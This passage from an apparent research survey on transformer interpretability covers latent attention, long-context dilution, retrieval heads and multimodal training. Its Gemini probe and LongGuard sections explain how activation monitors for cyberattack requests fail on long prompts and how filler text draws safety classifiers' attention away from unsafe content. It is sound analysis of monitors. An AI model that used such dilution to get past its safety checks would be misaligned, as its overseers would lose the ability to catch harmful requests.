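DeepSeek's latent attention leaves every token visible but changes what the model stores about it. Instead of separate keys and values for each head, the model stores one short vector c, from which each head derives its own:

c = D x

key for head h = [ Kₕ c ; position part ]

value for head h = Vₕ c

Here x is the residual stream (before a rescaling step that the formula omits), and the position part comes directly from x. The attention map still covers individual tokens, so tests such as prefix matching work as before. But patching c changes the keys and values of all heads at once, so it can't isolate one head's contribution.

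In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) trained a 24-layer model with 114 million parameters, in what appears to be the only direct study of head roles in this design. All five induction heads they found were in layer 12, and the strongest previous-token heads were in layers 2, 3 and 10, so the usual order, with previous-token heads before induction heads, seems to hold. The paper suggests that sharing c forces the induction heads into one layer. But it has no ordinary transformer trained on the same data for comparison, and a single training run can't show whether the pattern comes from the design or from chance. The study also didn't remove the heads to test whether the model uses them.

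S and colleagues also trained probes on c and on the residual stream in layer 12. Both probes identified story characters with 95.5% accuracy. When predicting which of 16 ranges a token's position fell in, accuracy was 21.7% from c and 37.2% from the residual stream. They conclude that c discards position, but random guessing would give only 6.25%, so c retains some position information.

### Attention to blocks of tokens

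DeepSeek (2026) combined windows, selection and compression in DeepSeek-V4. Some layers merge the keys and values of every 4 tokens into one entry and select up to 1,024 entries in the Pro version or 512 in the smaller Flash version. Other layers merge every 128 tokens and attend to all the resulting entries. Both kinds of layer also attend to the last 128 tokens uncompressed, and their heads have a learned sink term, as in gpt-oss.

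Beyond those 128 tokens, an attention map of DeepSeek-V4 shows blocks of tokens, not individual tokens. The usual definition of an induction head requires attention to the one token after an earlier match, so researchers would have to redefine it for blocks. The compression might also replace part of the circuit. In the layers that merge 4 tokens at a time, neighboring entries overlap and each draws on up to 8 tokens, so "Mrs" and "Dursley" could end up in the same entry without a previous-token head. Mamba's short convolution links neighboring tokens in a similar way. Nobody appears to have tested whether DeepSeek-V4 uses its compression like this. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a new version of the compressed layers with a hierarchical selector, which would need its own analysis.

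## Do findings from short prompts hold at a million tokens?

The attention heads that retrieve information in short texts seem to do the same job in texts of up to about 128,000 tokens, though less effectively. There is little evidence near a million tokens. The best comes from a proprietary model, where probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones, mainly because of how the probes combined the scores of individual tokens.

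### Why length dilutes attention

Suppose an attention head gives one token a score that is 10 higher than every other token's. With N other tokens in the text, softmax gives the target a weight of

weight = 1 / (1 + N · e^(−10))

The match doesn't get worse as the text grows, but the small weights of the other tokens add up. A probe that averages over all tokens has the same problem. The last column of the table is calculated for a hypothetical probe that scores each of the 50 tokens it should detect at 10 and all the others at 0.

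| Tokens in the text | Attention on the target | Average probe score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96% | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 69% | 0.05 |
| 100,000 | 18% | 0.005 |
| 1,000,000 | 2% | 0.0005 |

To keep 96% of the attention at a million tokens, the target would need a lead of about 17 instead of 10. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) proves that the necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the length if a fixed share of the tokens score close to the target. Attention may be easier to keep in real texts, since most tokens could score far below the target. But dilution can affect even heads that attend only a few tokens back. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) found that attention to a token one to three positions back declined with length roughly as this kind of formula predicts. The first step of an induction circuit could therefore weaken in a long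 text too, unless it takes place in a layer with a short attention window.

*LongGuard* (2026) separates the effect of diluting unsafe text with filler from the effect of input length. It studied six safety classifiers on inputs of 250 to 32,000 tokens. As the amount of filler grew, attention shifted from the unsafe passage to the filler. When the added text repeated the unsafe passage instead, attention to that passage was higher at 32,000 tokens than at 250.

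If dilution is the main problem, sharpening the softmax should help. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) tested this by multiplying the queries by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the input length. At 64,000 tokens, accuracy rose from 1% to 100% for finding a single hidden item and from 0% to 83% for finding one of several similar items. The heads must still have been scoring the right tokens highly, or sharpening would not have helped. Accuracy at following a chain of variables rose only to 21%, but the model could barely do that task at 16,000 tokens either.

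*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes retrieval failures in collections of about a million tokens to the same effect. Besides rescaling the scores, it tests restricting later layers to a shortlist of 256 documents. Learned selectors such as DeepSeek-V3.2's should also limit dilution, because fewer tokens share the attention. Among 2,048 selected tokens, a target whose score is 10 higher than the others' still gets 91% of the attention.

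### Probes inside Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues work at Google DeepMind, which gave them access to the activations of a proprietary model. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), they trained probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts. The long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens and consisted mostly of code, with the request at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code.

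The probes differ mainly in pooling, the step that turns a value for each token into one score for the prompt. Let xⱼ be the activation at token j. The simplest probe learns a direction w and averages:

score = average over j of w · xⱼ

An attention probe first passes each xⱼ through a small network, which gives yⱼ. It then computes a weighted average:

score = Σ exp(q · yⱼ) · (v · yⱼ) / Σ exp(q · yⱼ), over all tokens j

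Here, v measures the evidence at a token and q determines how much the token counts. The denominator covers the whole prompt, so length dilutes this score just as it dilutes attention inside the model. The MultiMax probe avoids this by using only the strongest token:

score = maximum over j of v · yⱼ

The rolling probe is a compromise that computes the attention probe's weighted average for each window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest. Probes can have several heads, each with its own q and v.

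The table shows the results in percent. The overall error is a weighted average over nine test sets, in which a false alarm on ordinary requests counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

| Probe and pooling | Missed, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 99.1 | 0.5 | 6.18 |
| Linear, highest running average | 1.7 | 13.6 | 8.63 |
| Attention, whole prompt | 87.9 | 0.0 | 3.53 |
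| Attention, switched to MultiMax after training | 0.0 | 44.0 | 21.93 |
| Attention, ten-token windows | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.64 |
| Design found by automated search | 4.8 | 1.7 | 2.53 |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.38 |

Better pooling recovered most of the loss. The design found by automated search had an overall error of 2.53%, close to the 2.38% of the probe trained on long prompts. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much, because their activations didn't fit in the accelerators' memory and had to be swapped in and out. But the overall error understates the remaining gap, because only two of the nine test sets contain long prompts. On long prompts alone, the design found by search missed more than three times as many attacks as the probe trained on them.

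Taking a maximum creates the opposite problem to averaging, because each extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in 100,000 exceeded the threshold by chance, the probe would raise a false alarm on about 1% of 1,000-token prompts but on nearly all 900,000-token prompts. Averaging over ten tokens makes a single outlier less likely to trigger the probe.

### Did the underlying directions hold?

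The first two rows of the table use linear probes trained the same way. Changing only the pooling reduced misses from 99.1% to 1.7%, so the original pooling caused the failure, and the direction w still responded to the relevant tokens.

If Gemini processes text from left to right, as GPT-style models do, later text can't change the activations of a request at the start of the prompt. In that case, only requests that come after a lot of code test whether the direction persists in a long context. If the three request positions were about equally common, a miss rate of 1.7% means the probe detected nearly all of these later requests too.

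It's less clear whether harmless tokens kept their usual scores. The linear probe's false alarms on long prompts rose from 0.5% to 13.6%, either because there were more chances for an outlier or because the long context shifted the activations along w. The new pooling also raised false alarms on harmless conversations about security, from 8% to 75%, so it probably caused at least part of the increase on long prompts. Scoring the same passage after a short and a long introduction would separate the two explanations.

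Directions can also change for reasons unrelated to length. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. They included prompts that told the model to give opposite answers, so that the probes wouldn't just learn which answer the model was about to give. They then replayed conversations in which a model discussed its own consciousness or came to describe itself as a god. Answers to general science questions mostly kept their positions along the direction, but answers to questions about the conversation's topic moved to the opposite side.

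This took only a few exchanges. A script written by a different model had much the same effect, but a science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker one, so the content and framing of the context matter more here than the number of tokens. A researcher who checked a probe only on general facts after a long conversation could conclude that the direction still worked when it had reversed for the conversation's topic. The Gemini study doesn't rule this out, because its long prompts surround the request with code rather than with a conversation that might change how the model represents the request.

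### What a retrieval head is

Retrieval heads copy needed information from a distant place in the context. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, identified them by hiding a sentence in texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and asking the model to repeat it. A head copies a token if its highest attention weight is on that token in the hidden sentence just as the model produces the same token. The retrieval score is

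score = (tokens of the sentence that the head copies) / (tokens in the sentence)

Only about 3–6% of heads scored above 0.1. Masking the top 50 reduced every tested model's score on the task to below 50 out of 100, while masking random heads had much less effect. With some of its retrieval heads masked, the model still wrote fluently but often invented an answer. In those cases, the remaining retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, the usual attention sink.

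The retrieval heads stayed the same when developers trained a model further. Retrieval scores correlated above 0.8 between Llama 2 7B and a version extended to 80,000 tokens, and between Mistral 7B and Mixtral, an MoE model probably built from it. Between model families, the correlation was below 0.1. The heads' locations therefore carry over when one model is built from another's weights, even if dense layers are replaced with MoE layers, but not between models trained separately.

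A fixed list of heads is still a simplification, because the active heads change from step to step. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, recorded which heads copied from the hidden sentence at each step. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of about 13 of the 1,024 heads did so at each step, but 238 did so at least once. The active heads' Jaccard similarity was 0.35 to the 20 highest-scoring heads and 0.12 to the top 100. The researchers conclude that the active heads don't simply rotate within a somewhat larger fixed pool.

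But the numbers support the opposite conclusion. If 13 heads are active, their similarity to a list of 100 can't exceed 13/100, or 0.13, so a value of 0.12 means nearly all of them were on the list. By the same calculation, about two thirds were in the top 20. The model seems to use a fairly stable pool of about a tenth of its heads, with different members active at different steps. Lin and colleagues also found that masking the heads active at each step did more damage than masking the same number of top-ranked heads. This is partly because they chose the active heads after seeing which ones were copying the right token. Still, an experiment that masks only the top 20 will leave about a third of the active heads in place.

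The list of retrieval heads also depends on what counts as retrieval. If a text mentions that Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower, a head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" and raise the logit of "Yuki". Wu and colleagues' test does not count this as retrieval, because the two tokens differ. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) instead measured how much each head's output from the relevant passage raises the answer's logit, minus a matched amount for the rest of the text. On questions that require this kind of inference, removing the top 50 heads by this measure from Qwen3-8B reduced the overlap between its answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to zero. Removing the top 50 by Wu and colleagues' test reduced it to 0.292. The texts were only 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long.

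### Do the same heads work in longer texts?

*HeadMem* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identified 16 retrieval heads in Llama-3.1-8B on texts of 16,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, masking these heads lowered the model's score on a set of retrieval tasks from 82.5 to 54.4, while masking random heads from the same layers typically left it at about 79. When the researchers used the heads' attention to select 2,048 tokens from texts of 128,000 tokens, the selection contained the answer to 81% of the questions.

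The researchers also applied the method to a million tokens, but that test is weaker evidence of how the model normally works. The model read the text in separate chunks of 4,096 tokens, the attention scores left out position information, and the researchers combined those scores with a keyword search. The result is consistent with matching by content among a million candidates, but it doesn't show what the heads do when a model reads a million tokens in one pass.

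The same study found that in some long-context tasks, finding the evidence is harder than combining it. In one 128,000-token task, Llama had to follow a chain of five statements. It scored 60.8 with the whole text, but 98.8 with a 2,048-token selection that the researchers made sure contained all five statements.

In *DYSCO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied retrieval heads as Qwen3-8B's performance declined on a task that required following a path through a list of connections. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, the model's accuracy at a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. The retrieval heads still ranked the right connection in the top 5% at most steps, but the attention they gave it fell sharply. This fits the dilution account, although the ranking measure gets easier to satisfy as the list grows, because the top 5% includes five connections in a list of 100 and 50 in a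 list of 1,000.

Ye and colleagues then used the retrieval heads to select important tokens and increased every head's attention to them. They added log β to the tokens' attention scores, which multiplies their weights by β before softmax rescales all the weights to sum to one. This gave a relative improvement of up to 25% on two demanding benchmarks at 128,000 tokens. The tokens selected using the retrieval heads must therefore have been useful at that length, even though the unmodified model didn't make full use of them.

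A training experiment offers less direct evidence. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, generated one set of answers with a normal model and another with its retrieval heads masked, then trained the model to prefer the first. The method, RetMask, raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score on long-context tasks at 128,000 tokens from 46.40 to 48.68. The researchers had identified the heads using texts of at most 5,000 tokens, and the training prompts averaged 64 tokens.

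Masking other heads also raised the score, to 47.19, so only about two thirds of the gain depends on choosing retrieval heads. For Qwen3-8B at the same length, masking random heads worked slightly better than RetMask. Ma and Okazaki attribute the weaker result to Qwen3 spreading retrieval over more heads than Llama does. A technique based on retrieval heads may therefore transfer poorly even between two dense transformers of similar size.

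### Position encoding

Retrieval also depends on how a model represents distance. Most current open models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which group the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotate every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score then depends on the distance between the two tokens. For each token of distance, pair i turns by

angle = θ^(−2i/d) radians

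where d is the length of the key and θ is a constant called the base. The first pair turns by a full radian per token, and later pairs turn more and more slowly. Developers usually raise θ to extend a model's context, which slows the rotation further.

In *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) tested which RoPE pairs retrieval heads need. Zeroing the slowest-rotating quarter of pairs in these heads reduced recall of a hidden password from 100% to 18%, while zeroing the same number of random entries left it at 98%. Removing the slow pairs from other heads had no effect. The results pointed in the same direction in five models from four families. Models with a higher base θ didn't have fewer retrieval heads, but the models also differed in data and design, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of θ.

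Most of these tests used at most 4,096 tokens. In OLMo-2-7B, where θ is 500,000 and d is 128, the slowest quarter of the pairs turn by less than 13 degrees over that distance, so they can compare content with little regard to position. Over a million tokens, the slowest pair would turn by about 140 degrees, enough to make a good match lower the score, and the fastest pair in this group would make more than eight full turns. OLMo-2 isn't built for such lengths, and models that are must avoid this problem, for example with a larger base. But the same pairs may play a different role at a million tokens than at 4,096.

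### The cost of tracing a long context

For T tokens, each head has a table of T² attention weights. Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Stream* that a single table takes 20 gigabytes at 100,000 tokens. They give the total for Gemma 3 4B as 3.84 terabytes, but the 34 layers of eight heads they list would need 5.4 terabytes. At a million tokens, one head's table would take two terabytes. Models can run without storing these tables because the software computes attention in small blocks and discards each one, but a researcher who wants to inspect every attention weight has to store the full tables.

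Activation patching doesn't use the tables, but it requires a new run for every activation tested. A million-token prompt has 1,000 times as many positions to patch as a 1,000-token prompt, and each full run takes at least 1,000 times as much compute. Patching every position therefore takes at least a million times as much compute.

Stream saves memory and computing time by searching for the important attention links without computing all the others. For each block of, say, 32 tokens, it divides the earlier text into k sections and keeps the most promising ones. It then splits these and repeats the selection until k small blocks remain. Memory use grows in proportion to T, and computing time only slightly faster. The researchers look for the smallest k at which the model still produces the same next two tokens.

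In reasoning texts of up to 10,000 tokens, the method removed 97–99% of the links. In searches for a hidden sentence in up to 20,000 tokens, it removed 90–96% and left the path to the sentence visible. Because the model runs without the removed links, the result is causal evidence that the remaining links are enough to preserve those two tokens. But that is a weak requirement, and the method doesn't trace the feed-forward layers. For long reasoning texts, it also identified different heads at different lengths, which Rosser and colleagues say needs further study.

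Another approach is to train the model to use fewer links. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained a version of Llama 3.2 1B with an 8,192-token context to use about 0.4% of its attention links. The sparse model found hidden items about as well as an ordinary version (91.9% against 91.8% on one test). However, a circuit traced in the sparse version may not be the one the original uses. The paper also calls interpretability at 64,000 to 128,000 tokens an open challenge.

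### The longest causal tests

Only one line of work appears to have changed what identified heads can do at about a million tokens, and its aim was to save memory. Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, gave each group of heads that shares keys and values a gate α between 0 and 1:

output = α · (attention to all tokens) + (1 − α) · (attention to the first and most recent tokens)

*DuoAttention* trained only the gates, keeping the model's final activations close to the original while pushing the gate values (α) down. Groups of heads with a high α kept full attention. In a version of Llama-3-8B extended to 1,048,000 tokens, the researchers restricted half the groups to the first 64 and last 256 tokens, and the model could still find a sentence hidden anywhere in the text. *CateKV* (2026) reports similar success with a related method from 20,000 to a million tokens. It also reports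 that DuoAttention's accuracy dropped noticeably when fewer than 30% of the heads kept full attention.

| Intervention | Longest context in tokens | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting half the groups of heads to the first and most recent tokens | 1,048,000 | Xiao and colleagues |
| Raising attention to tokens chosen by retrieval heads | 128,000 | Ye and colleagues |
| Blocking one of a hybrid's two memories | 84,000 on average | Lee and colleagues |
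| Masking identified retrieval heads | 32,000 to about 50,000 | Ma and colleagues; Wu and colleagues |
| Removing slow position pairs | 8,192 | Bayram |
| Removing heads that retrieve by meaning | 5,000 | Gema and colleagues |
| Tracing paths from a hidden sentence to the output | 1,000 | Rosser and colleagues |

The table omits the Gemini probes because they read activations without changing them. DuoAttention shows that a model can find a sentence among a million tokens without half its groups of heads attending to distant text. The result doesn't show what algorithm the other half runs, and half is far more than the 3–6% of heads that Wu and colleagues identified. A more informative experiment would take the few retrieval heads found at 5,000 tokens, mask them at a million, and compare the damage with that from masking as many random heads.

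## Does native multimodality change how a model processes text?

Training on images seems to leave most of a language model's text processing intact, but it can change which of several mechanisms the model relies on. The evidence comes mainly from text models that developers later extended with vision. No published study appears to have compared the internal mechanisms of a natively multimodal model with those of an otherwise identical text-only model.

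Whether findings from text-only models carry over to a multimodal model depends on whether training on images changes how the model processes text, not on how similarly it processes images and text. A model could use different components for images and text and still process text exactly as a text-only model does, or it could use the same components for both and process text differently as a result.

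### Three ways to feed in an image

The oldest of the three designs adds a vision encoder to a finished text model. The encoder, a separate network trained on images, cuts the picture into patches and computes a vector for each one. A small connector maps these vectors to the width of the text model's residual stream, so that they can enter the sequence like token embeddings. Further training on images with text adjusts the connector and usually the text model too. LLaVA-More, for example, adds an encoder to Llama 3.1 8B and represents each image with 575 vectors.

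In joint training with an encoder, data takes the same path, but the language model learns from both images and text during its main training. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes this design for most sizes of Gemma 4. Gemma 4 31B has a 550-million-parameter vision encoder, which Google kept frozen while the language model learned to use its output.

Gemma 4 12B has no separate encoder for images or sound. It takes an image in patches of 48 × 48 pixels, each with 6,912 numbers (three color values per pixel). A single matrix turns these numbers into a vector for the language model, and the model adds information about the patch's position in the image. Another matrix turns each 40-millisecond chunk of sound, which has 640 samples, into a vector. The language model's layers have to do everything else that an encoder would do.

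Both of the last two designs count as natively multimodal, and Google's description of Gemini 3 Pro fits either.

### Features that respond to both text and images

The best-known evidence for shared features comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a proprietary Anthropic model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the model's middle layer, using only text. Some of the features also responded to images. For instance, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was active both for text that mentioned the bridge and for pictures of it.

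This shows that the model represents some concepts the same way in text and images, but not how common such features are. Templeton and colleagues picked their detailed examples for their clear interpretations, and they chose the middle layer because they expected abstract features there. Training only on text also doesn't push an SAE to learn features that respond only to images, so the method would miss much of what text and images don't share.

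A preliminary note by Tarng, Goel and Kauvar in *Circuits Updates* (2025) also reports "cross-modal" features. In the example that Willison (2025) quotes in *Visual Features Across Modalities*, one feature is active on the eyes of a face whether the face is drawn in keyboard characters, written as code for a vector drawing or described in prose. All three inputs are text, so the example doesn't show that the feature also responds to photographs.

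Other work finds that models often represent the same concept along different directions for images and text. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) reports that separate SAEs for each medium reconstruct activations more accurately than one shared SAE. A text-trained SAE is therefore likely to reconstruct image-token activations less accurately, even if some features clearly work for both.

### The same task with different components

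Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, compared whole circuits in Qwen2-VL 7B, Pixtral 12B and Gemma 3 12B. They wrote an image version and a text version of five tasks, such as counting the bananas in a picture and counting the word "banana" in a list. For each version, they looked for the smallest set of attention heads and neurons that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance when they replaced all other activations with those from a different prompt.

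On average, the text and image circuits shared only 18% of their components, after a correction for chance. The researchers then swapped parts of the two circuits to test whether different components performed the same function.

| Part of the prompt | Shared components | Effect of swapping the text and image components |
|---|---|---|
| The picture or list | Almost none | Performance falls to the level of random components |
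| The question | 12% | Little change |
| The last token, where the answer forms | 38% | Little change |

So the models process pictures and lists differently, but they process the question and produce the answer in interchangeable ways. Some of the difference in components may come from the circuit search itself, since the circuits found for a single text task can vary with the prompts. Comparing circuits found for the same text task on different prompts would show how much of the difference comes from the search.

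Of the three models, Qwen2-VL was built by adding vision to a text model, while Gemma 3's language model was trained on text and images together from the start. Both had mostly separate circuits for the two, so joint training alone evidently doesn't merge them.

Nikankin and colleagues also found that image vectors come to resemble the matching text vectors only in later layers, after much of the image information has already moved to the question's vectors. They therefore recorded the image vectors in a later layer and ran the model again with those vectors pasted into an earlier layer. This method, called back-patching, raised accuracy on the image tasks by 4.6 percentage points on average and closed about 32% of the accuracy gap between the image and text tasks. They reported results for the best of many pairs of layers, which may have inflated the gain. Back-patching text prompts helped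 less in about 79% of cases, but the models were already more accurate on text and had less room to improve.

In newer work with different tools, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) also found separate visual circuits in vision-language models. They traced connections between features and found that these circuits can handle mathematical reasoning, then confirmed the circuits' effects by steering features and patching.

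### Where an encoder-free model mixes its inputs

In a model without an encoder, text, images and sound could in principle mix from the first layer. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, tested this in Gemma 4 12B and Inkling-Small, an MoE model from Thinking Machines. They gave Gemma each of 1,000 speech recordings several times, with different accompanying text and pictures. The vectors at the audio positions hardly changed in the first 12 of the model's 48 layers, with a similarity well above 0.9 out of a maximum of 1, but they diverged in later layers.

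A patching experiment gave a matching result. The researchers processed the text, picture and sound of a question separately up to a chosen layer, then combined the vectors and ran the remaining layers. Gemma normally answered 40.4% of these questions correctly. Its accuracy stayed near that level when they combined the vectors at or before layer 12, but fell to 25%, the same as guessing, when they combined them much later. The early layers therefore act much like separate encoders, even though they use the same weights for all three inputs.

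Inkling-Small shows why the patching was necessary. Context barely changed its image and audio vectors through most of the network, which suggested that the inputs hardly mixed. But its accuracy also fell, from 43.8% to about 37%, when the runs stayed separate beyond layer 12. Harwath and colleagues found that the tokens marking the boundaries between inputs changed sharply at that depth, which a researcher looking only at image tokens would have missed. They suggest that the model keeps most of its cross-modal information in these boundary tokens.

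Early layers may have less capacity left for text if they also have to work as encoders, but one result suggests that the loss may be small. Harwath and colleagues trained much smaller networks to imitate how Gemma's first 12 layers process audio. A network with about 7% as many parameters kept most of the performance on a set of speech tests. But this doesn't show which neurons audio and text share. A neuron that seems to respond to one word in text experiments could also respond to a sound or a patch of color, which text prompts alone would never reveal.

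### Text scores and text features after visual training

Training on images has little effect on a model's text performance. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) trained models on combinations of 0 to 100 billion text tokens and 0 to 100 billion multimodal tokens, and found that the visual data had minimal effect on text performance. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter text model on a trillion tokens, then added vision in several ways. Text scores stayed within a point of a text-only control's. Both comparisons are well controlled, but models with equal scores can still use different mechanisms, as transformers and Mamba do on recall tasks.

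In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) took existing SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and trained them further on LLaVA-More, the multimodal model built from it. The SAEs adapted to text tokens left 0.5% of the variance unexplained, compared with 3.7% for those adapted to image tokens. In all layers, the text features also kept nearly their original directions. Most findings from Llama's SAEs should therefore still apply to text in LLaVA-More.

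About 5% of features had both changed direction noticeably and become active in prompts with images. Some of these encode spatial relations. Removing one feature for "above" lowered accuracy on questions about that relation by 15.5 percentage points, but lowered accuracy on general questions about images by only 0.1 points. The 5% figure depends on the researchers' cutoffs, because they counted only features among the quarter that had changed direction the most. Starting from the old SAEs and training them briefly also biases the results toward finding little change. All the text tokens came from questions about images, so the study doesn't directly cover prompts that contain only text.

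In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) compared seven text models with multimodal models built from them. They tested both on text alone, using written descriptions of scenes and questions that required knowing, for example, that a dog is a mammal. Six of the seven multimodal models did better than their text-only counterparts.

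But their knowledge of categories had barely changed. In most pairs, both models did about equally well on direct questions such as whether a cat is an animal. The researchers also compared how the two models in each pair arrange concepts in the final matrix, which converts the residual stream into token scores, and found correlations of 0.95 to 0.99. They conclude that visual training helps a model use what it already knows. The final matrix doesn't show what happens in earlier layers, so a change in how the model uses its knowledge could still involve different circuits.

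### A change in how models link facts

Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, provide the clearest evidence that visual training can change a text mechanism. Suppose a prompt lists a red circle and a green triangle, then states that the circle is item A and the triangle is item B. The model has to name the red item. It can do this in at least two ways:

- With positional binding, the model notes that red belongs to the first pair and that the circle does too, then picks the item linked to the first pair. It never connects "red" with "circle" directly.
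- With symbolic binding, it copies "red" to the circle, or "circle" to the question, and looks up the item by that content.

Buzeta and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on text versions of this task with at most eight objects. They then trained some copies on pictures of the objects, and finally on a mixture of pictures and text. Pictures take up many positions, so they might help simply by exposing the model to longer sequences. To control for this, the researchers inserted filler tokens into the text. The table shows accuracy on text prompts with more than eight objects.

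| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Text | 37.2 |
| Text with filler | 57.5 |
| Text, then pictures, then both | 69.5 |
| Text, then pictures, then both, with filler | 83.6 |

Patching showed that the text-only model relied almost entirely on positional binding in its last layer, while the picture-trained models mostly used symbolic binding, even on text. The researchers attribute this to pictures, where an object can appear anywhere, so its position doesn't help find the answer. The models kept using symbolic binding when they went back to text. Whether a model looked up the item by color or by shape depended on the vision encoder and the random starting weights.

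The shift is smaller in real models. The next table shows the ratio of symbolic to positional binding strength at the layer where binding had the largest effect.

| Generation | Text model | Multimodal model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 1.383 | 1.499 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.218 | 1.282 |
| Qwen3 | 1.819 | 2.463 |

All three text models already relied more on symbolic than on positional binding, so the multimodal versions changed the balance between existing mechanisms. The change was largest in Qwen3, where retrieval also improved. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.0% on one text-only task, compared with 62.6% for Qwen3-8B. But Buzeta and colleagues used the models as released, and other training, such as more text or longer inputs, may have improved retrieval in the multimodal versions. Only the small transformers give good evidence that pictures caused the change.

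A researcher who found a positional circuit in a text-only model should therefore test for it again in a multimodal one. The two methods give the same answer on ordinary prompts, so the test has to use patching or lists longer than those the model saw in training.

### Do models use visual representations to reason about text?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, make a stronger claim. They argue that multimodal models use representations shaped by vision even when they read only text. For each of ten models, they computed a direction v that separates text from images:

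v = (average text vector − average image vector) / length of this difference

They then removed some or all of this direction from the residual stream while the model solved text problems:

new h = h − α · (h · v) · v

Here h is the residual stream vector, and α = 1 removes the direction completely. In Chameleon-7B, which turns images into tokens from the same vocabulary as words, removing the direction lowered accuracy by 27.6 percentage points on a task about following written directions and raised it by 5.6 points on true-or-false logic. None of the random directions tested had a comparable effect, so the direction matters for this kind of reasoning.

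Whether multimodal training created this dependence is much less certain. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it largely did in Chameleon, because removing the same direction from text-only LLaMA-7B lowered performance by only 2.0 points. But Meta trained Chameleon from scratch, so its directions need not match LLaMA-7B's, and a direction copied from Chameleon is probably close to a random one in LLaMA-7B. LLaMA-7B could depend just as much on a direction of its own, which this experiment wouldn't detect.

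The Qwen models are a better test because the multimodal versions started from the text models' weights. When the researchers removed a direction computed in Qwen2.5-VL from the text-only Qwen2.5-7B, scores fell 18.5 points more on spatial tasks than on control tasks. The text model therefore used that direction before any visual training. For Qwen3-8B, the difference between spatial and control tasks was about 34 points in the text model and 30 in the multimodal one.

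Zhang and colleagues describe this as multimodal training amplifying and purifying an existing structure. The Qwen3 comparison supports only the claim about purifying. The removal lowered scores on all tasks by about 5 points in the text model but didn't affect the controls in the multimodal one, so the effect became more selective without becoming larger. Qwen3's training data isn't fully public, so its text model may also have been trained on some visual data. The Qwen results are mostly reassuring for applying findings from text-only models to multimodal ones, since the direction carried over between the two versions.

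### What the Gemma 4 family can test

All of the mechanistic comparisons between real models that share weights involve vision added to an existing text model. Such a model already has working text circuits, and adding vision may leave them mostly in place. A natively multimodal model starts without those circuits, so it could develop different ones.

Gemma 4 allows a partial test because the way it handles images and sound varies by model size. The details in the table come from the technical report and Google DeepMind's model card.

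| | E4B | 12B | 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Encoder, 150 million parameters | Raw patches | Encoder, 550 million parameters |
| Sound | Encoder, 305 million parameters | Raw samples | Not accepted |
| Layers | 42 | 48 | 60 |
| Attention window in tokens | 512 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Token embeddings in every layer | Yes | No | No |

Researchers could run the same text prompts through the 12B and 31B models and look for induction heads, binding mechanisms and matching SAE features. If the 12B model's early layers are taken up with encoding, its text circuits might form at a greater relative depth than those in the 31B model. E4B and the 31B model both have vision encoders, so comparing them would give a rough idea of how much size alone matters.

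Comparisons within the Gemma 4 family are seriously confounded. The 12B and 31B models differ in size and depth, and only the 12B model was trained on audio. E4B isn't a clean baseline either, because it has a shorter attention window and extra embeddings. The larger problem is that every Gemma 4 model was trained on images, so comparing them can show whether leaving out the encoder affects text circuits, but not whether training on images does. The text-only Gemma 2 can't serve as a control because it is two generations older and differs in too many other ways.

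Models like those in *Beyond Language Modeling* would be better suited to this. A researcher could apply Buzeta and colleagues' binding test to one model trained on 100 billion text tokens and another trained on the same text plus 100 billion multimodal tokens. A third model with extra text in place of the multimodal data would separate the effect of images from the effect of longer training. Each version would also need several training runs.

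## Do open and closed models that agree do so for the same reasons?

Open and closed models that give the same answer often rely on the same sentence of the prompt, especially when one sentence states the answer outright, but in many other cases they don't. This evidence comes from the closed models' outputs, so it shows which parts of a prompt matter to them but not how they process those parts.

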